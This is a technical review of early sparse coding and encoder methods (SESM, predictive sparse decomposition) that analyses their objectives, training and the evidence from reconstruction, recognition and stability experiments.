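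Ranzato and colleagues describe their method as a crude approximation to maximum likelihood. Full likelihood training uses every possible code for an input, while SESM uses only the best one. This does little harm if one code is far better than the rest. Dropping the partition function is a larger change. The sparsity penalty lowers an upper bound on the partition function, which doesn't necessarily lower the partition function itself, and training never raises the energy of a particular unfamiliar input that has low energy. The bound is also loose for SESM, because the penalty discourages dense codes without forbidding them. The penalty is therefore better understood as a safeguard against flat energy surfaces than as an estimate of the partition function.

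One advantage of the approximation for learning features is that SESM minimizes the reconstruction error directly. Likelihood training doesn't necessarily produce good reconstructions, even if the energy is the reconstruction error, because likelihood depends only on differences in energy. Adding the same amount to the energy of every input leaves it unchanged. But SESM doesn't provide normalized probabilities, so it is a poor choice for estimating how likely an input is.

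### Comparison with restricted Boltzmann machines and PCA

The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) was the natural model to compare against, because it has almost the same architecture but avoids flat energy surfaces in a different way. It is a probabilistic model with binary units, and it also uses one matrix in both directions. Each hidden unit switches on with a probability given by a logistic function of $D^\top x+b$. Training uses contrastive divergence, which draws random samples close to the training data and raises their energy. This avoids computing the partition function.

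Ranzato and colleagues trained SESM, an RBM and PCA on the first 20,000 MNIST digits, with 200 components in each code. They encoded the test digits, rounded every coefficient to one of 5 or 256 evenly spaced levels, and reconstructed the digits from the rounded codes. For each method they measured the root mean square error of the reconstructions and the entropy of the codes, in bits per pixel. The entropy estimates how much storage the codes need if the components are compressed independently. With 200 components for 784 pixels, it can't exceed about 2.0 bits per pixel at 256 levels, or 0.6 at 5 levels.

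PCA had the lowest reconstruction error with fine rounding and the highest with coarse rounding. The RBM was very robust to coarse rounding, which the paper attributes to training on randomly sampled codes. SESM gave the best trade-off between reconstruction error and entropy.

The encoder alone produced the SESM codes in this test. The 2007 paper shows that these codes reconstruct digits well, which is better evidence for predicted codes than the 2006 paper offered. But the 2007 paper doesn't report comparable reconstruction errors for codes found by search, so the amortization gap remains unknown.

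For the recognition test, the same linear classifier was trained on each method's codes, using 10, 100 or 1,000 labeled digits per class and ten random training sets of each size. The RBM was competitive when labels were scarce. With larger training sets, SESM had the lowest error, at an intermediate level of sparsity. An RBM with the same error rate as SESM needed codes with higher entropy. The method with the lowest reconstruction error was not the best at recognition.

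From this, the paper concludes that the method with the best trade-off between reconstruction and entropy also had the best recognition. A link between the two is plausible, because a code that keeps most of the image in few bits has probably captured regularities useful to a classifier. But the evidence comes from three methods on one dataset, and Ranzato and colleagues put "coincidence" in quotation marks and leave the explanation to future work. They also ran SESM at five levels of sparsity and describe no similar tuning for the other two methods. Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to recognition, because in a later comparison on MNIST by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, PSD had the worst reconstructions and the best recognition.

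### A second stage without labels

SESM's filters for digits looked like pen strokes, while the RBM's had no obvious interpretation. On 8 by 8 patches of photographs, SESM learned edge detectors, broader patterns and filters for average brightness. It needed no preprocessing beyond scaling the pixel values, whereas the 2006 experiments had subtracted a mean.

Ranzato and colleagues then trained a second SESM on 20,000 of the first one's digit codes. It had only 10 units, and they raised $\alpha_s$ to 1 so that about one unit would be active for each digit. To see what a unit had learned, they switched on that unit alone and used both decoders to produce an image. The ten images looked like the ten digits, although training had used no labels. With other random starting weights, the model sometimes learned two shapes of 9 and no 4.

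Ranzato and colleagues describe this as discovering the mapping from pixels to class labels, which goes further than their evidence. They chose ten units and pushed the code toward a single active one, so the second stage was close to sorting the digits into ten clusters. They judged the result by eye and don't report how often the active unit matched the true digit. The result does show that the first stage's codes group digits of similar shape well enough for a simple second stage to find most of the classes. A deep belief network (a stack of RBMs) didn't produce such prototypes because it spreads each digit's description over many units.

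## Predictive sparse decomposition: the 2008 objective and how it is trained

The 2006 and 2007 models applied a logistic function to the code before multiplying it by the dictionary, so finding a code was not a convex problem. In predictive sparse decomposition, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues returned to the linear decoder and L1 penalty of ordinary sparse coding, and added one term that keeps the code close to an encoder's prediction. They also gave the encoder its own filters again.

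### The loss and the encoder

For an input $x$ and a code $z$, the loss is

$$L(x,z)=\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1+\alpha\|z-F(x)\|_2^2,\qquad F(x)=G\tanh(Wx+b).$$

The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$, and the prediction error weighted by $\alpha$. When the dictionary and the encoder are fixed, the loss is convex in $z$, so the search for $z$ can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

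The encoder $F$ takes the dot product of the input with each of $m$ filters, the rows of $W$. The biases $b$ shift the point at which each unit's output crosses zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The diagonal matrix $G$ then multiplies each unit's tanh output by a separate gain. For 64 atoms and patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the encoder has 5,184 filter weights, 64 biases and 64 gains.

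Unlike the logistic function, tanh can produce negative values. A negative coefficient adds an atom with light and dark reversed, so a single atom can represent an edge of either polarity. Reversing the contrast of a patch reverses the sign of every coefficient in its exact sparse code, and does the same to the output of a tanh encoder without biases. Ranzato's dissertation and Kavukcuoglu's, *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition* (2011), both describe PSD without the biases.

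The gains are necessary because the atoms have unit length, so the strength of a feature has to be expressed entirely by its coefficient. In the experiments with photographs, the pixels had a standard deviation of 1, so a typical patch of 81 pixels has a length of about 9. If such a patch looked exactly like one atom, the coefficient would have to be close to 9, but tanh never exceeds 1. Larger filter weights wouldn't help, because they only push tanh closer to its limit. Longer atoms would help, but they would bring back the scaling problem that unit length prevents. With a gain of 10, the unit outputs 9 when tanh is 0.9.

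Kavukcuoglu and colleagues say the encoder needs a nonlinearity because the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary overlap, which prevents a linear encoder from producing sparse codes. In the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the third atom is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. If a linear encoder maps the first two atoms to the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it has to map the third to (0.6, 0.8, 0), but the sparse code for that atom is (0, 0, 1). Some nonlinearity is therefore necessary, though tanh is not an obvious choice. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016) points out that tanh makes it difficult to produce outputs near zero.

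### The two training steps

For each training input, the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the dictionary and the encoder fixed and minimize the loss over $z$, starting from the encoder's prediction $F(x)$. Call the result $\hat z$.
2. Hold $\hat z$ fixed and take one gradient step on $D$, $W$, $b$ and $G$. Then rescale each atom to unit length.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used gradient descent for the search, but any other optimizer would do. Whatever the method, each coefficient at the minimum satisfies

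$$\hat z_i=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,h_{\lambda/2}\Big(d_i^\top\big(x-\sum_{k\neq i}d_k\hat z_k\big)+\alpha F_i(x)\Big),$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th atom and $h$ is the shrinkage function. This differs from the condition for the exact code mainly in the encoder's prediction, which enters with weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, the search averages the prediction with the atom's match to what the other atoms leave over, and then shrinks the average by $\lambda/4$. Explaining away therefore takes place during training, even though the encoder has no connections between its units.

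The prediction term also makes the search faster. ISTA was slow on the three-atom example because the code could change in some directions without altering the reconstruction. The prediction error rises when the code moves away from $F(x)$ in any direction, so the combined loss has no such flat directions. For the three-atom dictionary with $\alpha=1$, a suitably sized ISTA step cuts the distance to the minimum by at least a third, so ten steps leave less than 2% of the starting distance. *Autoencoders*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, similarly reports that a reasonable code can take as few as ten gradient steps.

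The dictionary update is the same as in ordinary sparse coding, with $\hat z$ as the code. For unit $i$ of the encoder, let $e_i=\hat z_i-F_i(x)$ be the prediction error, $w_i$ the filter, $g_i$ the gain and $t_i$ the output of tanh before the gain. If the step size $\eta$ absorbs the constant factors, then

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i+\eta\alpha\,e_i t_i,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\alpha\,e_i\,g_i(1-t_i^2)\,x,$$

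and the bias changes like the filter, but without the factor $x$. The factor $1-t_i^2$ is the slope of tanh. It is largest when the output is zero, so units that are nearly off keep learning, and the saturation problem of the 2006 model doesn't arise.

These updates treat $\hat z$ as a constant, although it depends on the dictionary and the encoder. The gradient is still correct because, at the minimum, a small change in the code leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to differentiate through the search.

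The dictionary update doesn't include the prediction error, and the encoder update doesn't include the reconstruction error, so the two sets of parameters influence each other only through $\hat z$. The encoder pulls the code toward its prediction, and the atoms then adjust to reconstruct the input from that code.

### The role of $\alpha$

A case with one number shows what $\alpha$ does. Let the input be 2, the dictionary a single atom of length 1, the encoder's prediction 1, and $\lambda=0.5$. The loss is

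$$(2-z)^2+0.5\,|z|+\alpha(z-1)^2,$$

and its minimum is at $z=(1.75+\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$. The last column of the table gives the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty at that code.

| $\alpha$ | Code | Loss without the prediction term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.375 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| Infinite (limit) | 1 | 1.50 |

The code at $\alpha=0$ is 1.75, whereas the earlier one-number example with the same input and $\lambda$ gave 1.5, because the PSD loss omits the factor ½ in front of the reconstruction error and the same $\lambda$ therefore has half the effect. Kavukcuoglu's dissertation restores the ½ in front of the reconstruction error but doesn't put one in front of the prediction error. With that formula, $\alpha=1$ would give a code of 1.17, so values of $\alpha$ from different papers aren't directly comparable.

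At $\alpha=0$ the method becomes sparse coding. The encoder no longer affects the code, and its updates vanish because they are proportional to $\alpha$, so it has to be trained separately, by regression on the codes from the search. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried this after learning the dictionary and found similar recognition accuracy, but the predicted codes were usually less sparse and the whole training took considerably longer.

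Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in all the experiments they report. The search then finds a compromise between the sparse coding solution and the encoder's output, which shifts as the encoder learns. If the encoder in the example learned to output 1.375, the next search would give 1.56, and further rounds would bring both values to 1.75. The loss can never be lower than the sparse coding loss for the same dictionary, and it equals that loss if the encoder outputs the exact codes. With a flexible enough encoder, every finite positive $\alpha$ would therefore have the same best solution as sparse coding. The choice of $\alpha$ changes this solution only because a single layer of filters followed by tanh can't reproduce the exact codes.

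**Infinity.** As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the code has to equal the encoder's output. Substituting $F(x)$ for $z$ gives

$$\|x-D\,F(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|F(x)\|_1 ,$$

which is the loss of an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its hidden code. The search disappears, and backpropagation trains the encoder directly. In the one-number example, the backpropagated gradient would push the encoder's output upward with a strength of 1.5. The corresponding signal at finite $\alpha$ is $2\alpha(\hat z-1)$, which is 0.75 at $\alpha=1$ and approaches 1.5 as $\alpha$ grows. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe PSD from this end, as a kind of autoencoder whose codes have some freedom that can improve the reconstruction.

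### Evidence on the autoencoder limit

This limit is plain autoencoder training, which worked for codes not much larger than the input but gave worse features for highly overcomplete codes. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had already noted this in 2008, without showing the experiments.

Ranzato's dissertation repeats the remark and includes experiments of this kind in an appendix. One of them used 405 units for patches of 9 by 9 pixels, five times as many units as pixels. Reconstruction error is reported as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher figure means a smaller error. The encoder trained with free codes reached 15.7 decibels and the autoencoder version 12.9, which means the autoencoder's squared error was nearly twice as large. But the autoencoder's codes had a lower L1 norm, 3.4 against 5.6, so neither encoder was better on both measures. A search with the dictionary learned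 at finite $\alpha$ beat the autoencoder on both, with 14.6 decibels and an L1 norm of 2.8. That suggests a better dictionary, although the comparison used a search for one model and only an encoder for the other.

On Caltech 101, the version with free codes classified 47% of the images correctly and the autoencoder version 45%. This test used 128 units for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, half as many units as pixels, so it provides little evidence about highly overcomplete codes. Ranzato also bases the conclusion that the search is crucial for such codes on a visual comparison of the filters. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, but the loss function suggests why it could be true.

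If no coefficient changes sign during the search, the error that the encoder has to correct is

$$\hat z-F(x)=(D^\top D+\alpha I)^{-1}\Big[D^\top\big(x-D\,F(x)\big)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\operatorname{sign}(\hat z)\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is half the signal that backpropagation would send to the encoder's outputs. Free codes multiply it by an inverse matrix that accounts for the overlap between atoms. Suppose, ignoring the sparsity penalty, that ten atoms are identical and the reconstruction lacks one unit of their common pattern. A step equal to the bracketed expression would raise each of the ten coefficients by 1, adding ten units. Gradient descent therefore needs a small step size to avoid overshooting, which slows the rest of its learning. The search at $\alpha=1$ raises each coefficient by 1/11, for a total of 0.91 units. A highly overcomplete dictionary has many similar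 atoms, so this correction should matter more there. Ranzato's appendix doesn't test this explanation.

In *Distributed optimization of deeply nested systems*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2012) turn the limit into a training method for deep networks. They give each hidden unit a free value for every training example, add a quadratic penalty for deviating from the value the network computes for that unit, and gradually increase the penalty's weight. They prove that, under mild conditions, this leads to a minimum of the original network's loss. They also point out that PSD and similar methods solve a different problem, whose solution doesn't minimize that loss.

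This is a drawback if the goal is the best possible autoencoder, but not if the goal is a sparse code that a search could also have found. Changing $\alpha$ during training can combine the two goals. Ranzato suggests starting with free codes and later fixing them to the encoder's output, which would make the search unnecessary in the final phase.

### Two kinds of inference

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe two ways to compute a code after training, which they call optimal and approximate inference. Optimal inference repeats the search used in training, with two multiplications by potentially large matrices in every iteration. Approximate inference uses the encoder's output $F(x)$, which takes one matrix multiplication, and was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search in their tests. They used only approximate inference for recognition.

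*Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network* (2010), which calls PSD "sparse coding with an encoder", describes the predicted code as quite close to the optimal one for inputs near regions with many training examples. Training does not constrain the encoder elsewhere. During optimal inference, the reconstruction term can still correct a bad prediction, but the prediction term pulls the code toward it.

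Optimal inference doesn't give the exact code, because it minimizes all three terms of the loss, including the prediction error. In the one-number example with $\alpha=1$, the exact code is 1.75, optimal inference gives 1.375 and approximate inference gives 1. Whether 1.75 or 1.375 should count as the correct answer depends on the purpose of the prediction term.

### Approximation or regularizer

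Bengio and colleagues interpret this term in two ways. PSD can be an approximation to sparse coding that provides a fast encoder, or the term can be a regularizer, a penalty that steers training toward codes that a smooth and efficient encoder can nearly compute.

If PSD is an approximation, the exact code is the standard, and any deviation from it is an encoder error. Ranzato gives this view a probabilistic basis by assuming that each input is a weighted sum of atoms plus Gaussian noise, and that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The exact code is then the most probable code for the input, and Ranzato shows that an encoder trained after the dictionary is a least-squares approximation to that code. This argument applies to separate training, but PSD normally trains the dictionary and encoder together.

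Joint training is the main reason to regard the term as a regularizer. Suppose a dictionary contains the same atom twice, and an input needs a total coefficient of 1 for it. The sparse coding loss is the same whether one copy gets the whole coefficient or the two share it, but the prediction term favors the split closest to the encoder's output. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues expected this to happen on a larger scale, with their loss leading to atoms and codes that are easy to predict where sparse coding has several solutions. *Autoencoders* names this as the difference between PSD and training an encoder afterward. A later method from LeCun's group, *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021), adds the same kind of penalty to the objective that FISTA minimizes, with the stated aim of finding codes that its encoder can learn.

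If predictability is part of the goal, the correct code is the result of optimal inference, which depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary. The exact code is no longer the standard, because it solves a problem that ignores how hard the code is to predict. This is reasonable for some purposes, such as classification. Exact codes are unstable because they switch abruptly between near-identical atoms, and those switches are of little use to a classifier.

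The disadvantage is that an encoder can then look accurate only because the code it is compared with has moved toward its prediction. In the one-number example, the sparse coding loss and the full PSD loss are both 1.50 at the predicted code, because the prediction error there is zero. The exact code has a sparse coding loss of 0.94, so the amortization gap is 0.56. The minimum of the full PSD loss is 1.22, so the gap measured against that is 0.28. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 without changing the encoder would move the code from the search to 1.07, which would reduce the second gap to 0.05 but leave the amortization gap at 0.56.

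The amortization gap is measured with the dictionary fixed, so it does not show whether joint training made the dictionary itself worse. If joint training favors atoms whose codes are easy to predict, the dictionary may be worse for sparse coding than one trained without an encoder, even with an exact solver. Measuring this would require comparing exact codes from a jointly trained dictionary with exact codes from one trained without an encoder. In the 2008 experiments, recognition accuracy was similar when the dictionary and encoder were trained separately, which suggests that joint training had a modest effect on the atoms, at least for that task.

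### The sparse autoencoder as a limiting case

A sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty minimizes

$$\|x-D\,f(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_1,\qquad f(x)=\max(0,\,Wx+b).$$

This is the PSD loss at infinite $\alpha$, given in Kavukcuoglu's dissertation, except that the encoder uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,v)$, instead of $G\tanh(v)$. Many sparse autoencoders also add a learned offset to the reconstruction, as SESM did.

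Switching to ReLU makes the gains unnecessary, because ReLU has no upper limit and multiplying its output by a positive gain is the same as multiplying the unit's filter and bias by that gain. The atoms still need a fixed length, or an equivalent constraint, for the same reason as in sparse coding.

ReLU also produces exact zeros, which tanh does only at a single point. With a negative bias, it works like the positive half of the shrinkage function. But its slope is zero whenever a unit is off, so a unit that is off for every input stops learning. Ranzato had this problem when training autoencoders with the shrinkage function, whose flat section around zero could leave some filters without updates. In the dissertation, Ranzato replaced the flat section with a smooth curve and kept the encoder's filters at unit length.

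Bengio and colleagues observe that few papers on sparse autoencoders at the time used the L1 penalty, even though it seems the most natural choice given its role in sparse coding. Several instead used methods that pushed each unit's average activity toward a fixed target.

At infinite $\alpha$, the encoder's output is the only code the model allows, so optimal and approximate inference are the same. There is no search even during training, so the atoms never compete directly to explain an input. They affect one another only through the reconstruction error that backpropagation sends to the encoder. A sparse autoencoder therefore has no amortization gap under its own loss, however poor its encoder is. Finding the gap requires keeping the learned dictionary, letting the code vary freely, and running a solver on the sparse coding objective.

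## How close the predicted codes came to the exact ones

In their 2008 report on PSD, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues computed exact codes with feature-sign search and measured how far the encoder's predicted codes were from them, a comparison missing from the 2006 and 2007 papers. They didn't compare the codes' energies, so the amortization gap remains unknown, but the results indicate how much of an exact code a single layer of filters can recover.

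### Signal-to-noise ratios

The test used 20,000 patches of 9 by 9 pixels from the Berkeley photographs, normalized to zero mean and unit standard deviation, and codes with 64 units. Besides the exact codes and the output of PSD's encoder, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues computed the codes from optimal inference, the search that minimizes the full PSD loss. They also trained a separate encoder only to reproduce the exact codes. Each comparison treats one code as the signal and its difference from another code as noise:

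$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

The last column below converts this ratio into the error as a share of the signal's variance, which is $10^{-\text{SNR}/10}$.

| Signal | Approximation | SNR (decibels) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal inference | PSD encoder | 8.6 | 14% |
| Exact code | Optimal inference | 5.2 | 30% |
| Exact code | PSD encoder | 3.1 | 49% |
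| Exact code | Separately trained encoder | 3.2 | 48% |

PSD's encoder had an error of 49%. Predicting zero for every coefficient would give an error of 100%, assuming the coefficients average about zero, so the encoder missed about half the variance of the exact codes. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues concede a "lack of absolute precision", which understates the error.

The separately trained encoder, which was trained only to match the exact codes, did no better than PSD's encoder. If joint training had made PSD's encoder much less accurate, the separately trained one should have been clearly better. The encoder's form more likely limited its accuracy, because active units cannot suppress one another in a single layer of filters followed by tanh.

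The 14% error measures the encoder's distance from a code that the prediction term has already pulled toward the encoder's output, and that code differs from the exact one by 30%. If the codes from the two searches have similar variance, these two errors nearly add up to the encoder's total error of 49% against the exact code. Most of that total was therefore already present in the codes the encoder learned to predict. Joint training made the codes easier to predict but did not bring the encoder any closer to the exact code.

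The prediction term may not account for all of the 30%. The PSD loss is missing a factor of ½, so the same $\lambda$ has only half the effect it has in feature-sign search. With one atom of length 1, an input of 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, the exact code is 0.5. Without the ½, the code is 0.75 even with no prediction term, and the squared error is 25% of the squared exact code. For an input of 2, the codes are 1.5 and 1.75, and the error is only 3%. How much this affects the table depends on how large the coefficients were relative to $\lambda$, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues don't give the $\lambda$ they used there. Kavukcuoglu's dissertation prints the same four ratios next to a loss that includes the ½, so at most one of the two formulas can match the program that produced them.

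A signal-to-noise ratio also doesn't show whether the encoder found the right atoms. In the three-atom example from the first section, the exact code was (0, 0, 0.9) and the first step of ISTA gave (0.20, 0.28, 0.36). The error of that step is 51% of the squared length of the exact code, or 3.0 decibels, almost the same as for PSD's encoder. The code (0, 0, 0.26) has the same error, but it uses only the correct atom, with too small a coefficient. An error of 49% could come from codes with the right atoms but coefficients that are too small, codes with many wrong atoms, or something in between.

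### Speed

For codes of 64 units, the encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, and more than 800 times faster at the level of sparsity that gave the best recognition accuracy. The speedup varies because the encoder always does the same amount of computation, whereas feature-sign search updates its estimate of the active coefficients more often when there are more of them.

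The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the encoder's code has an error of 49% while the search runs until its code is exact. A fairer comparison would stop the search once its code was as accurate as the encoder's. A single step of ISTA starting from zero takes about as much computation as the encoder, but the 2008 report doesn't give the accuracy of a few such steps. Gregor and LeCun compared trained encoders with shortened searches two years later.

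### Object recognition on Caltech 101

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used Caltech 101 to test whether the missing half of the variance mattered for recognition. They converted each photograph to grayscale, reduced its longer side to 151 pixels, and normalized it as a whole. Then they normalized the contrast around each pixel, using a 9 by 9 window, and padded the image to 143 by 143 pixels. The recognition system had four steps:

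1. Compute a code of 64 coefficients at every position, which gives 64 feature maps of 128 by 128.
2. Take the absolute value of every coefficient.
3. Average neighboring positions, reducing each map to 30 by 30.
4. Classify the resulting 57,600 numbers with a linear support vector machine.

With 30 training images per class, the system classified 53% of the test images correctly.

The recognition system probably used larger filters than the signal-to-noise test did, because an image 143 pixels wide yields 128 positions if the filters are 16 pixels wide. A 16-by-16 filter covers 256 pixels, so the system's dictionary of 64 atoms may not have been overcomplete, and its encoder could have had a signal-to-noise ratio above 3.1 decibels. The 2008 report doesn't measure code accuracy and recognition on the same system.

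Kavukcuoglu's dissertation describes this system and reports the same 53% accuracy, but it includes a step that normalizes contrast across all 64 maps before the averaging. In later tests of a similar system with PSD filters, this step raised accuracy from 43.3% to 52.2%. The 2008 description may therefore have left out a step that affects accuracy far more than the choice between predicted and exact codes does.

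Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also ran the system with exact codes from feature-sign search to compare them with the predicted codes. At the same $\lambda$, the exact codes were usually sparser, so the researchers plotted accuracy against sparsity, measured as the average L1 norm of the codes. They conclude in the 2008 abstract that predicted codes gave "even better accuracy" than exact ones.

The evidence that the predicted codes work better than the exact ones is weak. According to the graph's caption, differences within 1% are not statistically significant, and the text doesn't give the size of the advantage. In the dissertation, Kavukcuoglu calls the predicted codes only slightly better. The summary of the 2008 report makes the weaker claim that the encoder doesn't compromise recognition accuracy, which fits the data better. This claim is also the one that mattered in practice, because equal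 accuracy with a hundredth of the computation is reason enough to use the encoder.

Matching the L1 norm corrects for the different effects of $\lambda$, but it doesn't give the codes the same number of nonzero coefficients, which is the usual sense of equally sparse. An exact code with four coefficients of 1 and a predicted code with 64 coefficients of 1/16 have the same L1 norm, though the first uses four atoms and the second uses all 64. Because of the tanh, the predicted codes had practically no zeros. If the classifier did do better with them, it could be because they were denser, not because an encoder produced them. Separating these explanations would have required exact codes with as many sizable coefficients as the predicted ones.

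### Reconstruction and recognition on MNIST

In another experiment, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues added PSD to the 2007 comparison of SESM, an RBM and PCA on MNIST, with the same numbers of training digits and labels. The codes now had 256 units, and the encoder alone produced PSD's codes. The team trained a linear classifier on each method's features, and another on the raw pixels.

Reconstruction error and recognition accuracy had already diverged in 2007, but this time the method with the worst reconstruction error, PSD, also had the best recognition accuracy on the test digits.

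The nonlinearity of PSD's encoder explains why PSD did better than raw pixels and PCA, even though raw pixels need no reconstruction and PCA has the lowest squared error of any linear code with the same number of components. PCA features are linear functions of the pixels, so a linear classifier can't compute anything from them that it couldn't compute from the pixels. The tanh in PSD's encoder gives the classifier nonlinear functions of the pixels, which it couldn't compute by itself. This doesn't explain why PSD also did better than the RBM and SESM, because their codes are nonlinear too.

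The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small even in an exact code, and the encoder then adds its own errors. Both could have contributed to PSD's poor reconstructions, but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report no reconstructions from exact codes for these digits, so their effects can't be separated. The experiment also includes no features from exact codes, so it doesn't show whether finding the codes by search would have made recognition better or worse.

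### Stability on video

The third advantage Kavukcuoglu and colleagues claimed for the encoder was stability. They learned a dictionary of 128 atoms with PSD and used it to encode "foreman", a standard test video, taking 784 patches from each of 400 frames. They counted how often each unit changed between negative, zero and positive from one frame to the next. Because the encoder produces no exact zeros, they set its smaller outputs to zero, using a threshold that gave the predicted and exact codes the same average number of zeros, with about 4% of the coefficients active.

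The dissertation gives the probabilities:

| Coefficient in one frame | Outcome in the next frame | Exact codes | Predicted codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Still positive | 59% | 95% |
| Negative | Still negative | 60% | 94% |
| Positive | Zero | 41% | 5% |
| Negative | Zero | 40% | 6% |

With 128 units, about five atoms were active for each patch. In the exact codes, about two of the five dropped out at every frame and others replaced them, while in the predicted codes one atom dropped out every three or four frames. Coefficients very rarely changed directly from positive to negative in either set of codes.

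The difference is large, but the test exaggerates it somewhat. Feature-sign search can leave a very small coefficient active in one frame and remove it in the next, and the test counts this as a full change. The threshold removes such small values from the predicted codes before changes are counted. A coefficient that falls from 5 to 0.5 counts as stable if it stays above the threshold, even though it now contributes little to the reconstruction. Applying a threshold to the exact codes too, or weighting each change by its size, would have made the comparison fairer.

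As a control, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also compared the predicted codes for random pairs of frames. A unit that was positive in one frame was positive in the other 59% of the time. If the active atoms in the two frames were unrelated, this would happen only about 2% of the time, since just 4% of all coefficients were active. Parts of the scene may have stayed the same throughout the video, or a few units may have been above the threshold for almost every patch. Units that are nearly always on are stable but carry little information. Without the same control for exact codes, we can't tell how much of the difference between the predicted and exact codes comes from smooth responses to motion.

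Predicted codes were more stable than exact ones. But when Kavukcuoglu shifted image patches by a few pixels, PSD's predicted codes still changed considerably more than features designed or trained to tolerate such shifts.

### Why smoothness could help a classifier

The group regarded instability as a defect of exact codes, not just a side effect of precision. In lecture slides, LeCun (2010) lists instability and slowness as reasons for replacing the search with PSD. Seung (2022) later derived the source of the instability in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*.

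Take two atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ of unit length, both active, with a dot product of $\rho$. As long as no coefficient reaches or leaves zero, the exact code is a linear function of the input. Adding $\epsilon(d_1-d_2)$ to the input raises the coefficient of $d_1$ by $\epsilon$ and lowers that of $d_2$ by $\epsilon$. The code moves a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt2$, but the input moves only $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, because the atoms nearly cancel. The ratio of the two distances is

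$$\frac{\|\Delta z\|}{\|\Delta x\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}} .$$

At $\rho=0.9$ the code changes 3.2 times as much as the input, and at $\rho=0.99$ ten times as much.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for a simple encoder whose filters equal the atoms and whose outputs are in the range where tanh with its gain is close to the identity. The outputs of the two units then change by $\epsilon(1-\rho)$ and $-\epsilon(1-\rho)$, and the ratio is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho=0.9$ this is 0.32, a tenth of the ratio for the exact code. The encoder is least sensitive in the direction in which the exact code is most sensitive. A trained encoder's filters can differ from the atoms, so its ratio will not be exactly this low.

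This matters for recognition because the difference between two similar atoms often looks like a small movement. Seung learned 784 atoms from MNIST digits and found that subtracting one overlapping atom from another gave a result that resembled a slight shift of a pen stroke. Exact codes were more sensitive to a slight warping of a digit than to an equally large change toward a different digit. For one digit with 122 active atoms, no two atoms overlapped by more than about 0.6, which on its own gives a ratio of only 1.6, but combinations of many atoms canceled more completely and raised the ratio to 6.3.

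Exact codes did worse than raw pixels for every number of labels Seung tried with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training example. A linear classifier learned to ignore the instability of the codes if it had enough examples. With more than ten labels per class, it did better on exact codes than on pixels, but never better than on the output of a network with random weights.

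Seung didn't test a trained encoder, so these results support only the half of the argument for PSD that concerns exact codes. They may also overstate the problem for the Caltech 101 system, which averages neighboring positions before it classifies. Seung lists such averaging among the remedies others had used to make sparse codes less sensitive. It would have stabilized the exact codes too, which could explain why the two kinds of code were so close in accuracy.

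Smoothness also helps when a system has several trained stages. Bengio and colleagues note that exact codes can be non-differentiable. This had led other researchers to look for smoother versions of sparse coding that later stages could help train. PSD's encoder is differentiable everywhere, so backpropagation can pass through it.

### How much accuracy a classifier needs

Other experiments also showed that a classifier doesn't need accurate codes. Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, studied the feature extractor $\max(0,\,D^\top x-\lambda)$, which has no trained encoder and had done well on several image benchmarks. Denil proved that it is the first step of ISTA, with a step size of 1, for sparse coding with nonnegative coefficients. The tests used 1,600 atoms, patches of 6 by 6 pixels, and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. With two of the solvers tested,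 classification was less accurate after many iterations than after one. Denil describes closeness to the optimal code and classification accuracy as "surprisingly uncorrelated".

This doesn't mean exact codes are worse. Denil chose $\lambda$ to give the best accuracy after one step, and points out that converged codes usually do best with a different value.

Experiments that Coates and Ng published in 2011 provide evidence that the search helps. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) interprets them as suggesting that sparse coding is a better encoder than RBMs and sparse autoencoders, but not a better way to learn a dictionary. Neither alternative has explaining away, so on this reading the search improves the features. Denil, however, reports from the same experiments that sparse coding and the one-step features often don't differ significantly. Both readings can be right if the search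 helps on some tasks and adds little on others.

Kavukcuoglu's dissertation compares two encoders more directly, using a version of PSD trained on whole images. One encoder used tanh. The other, which Kavukcuoglu introduced to approximate sparse codes more closely, used a smooth form of the shrinkage function. Recognition accuracy on Caltech 101 was 57.1% with the tanh encoder and 57.3% with the shrinkage encoder, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of about half a point.

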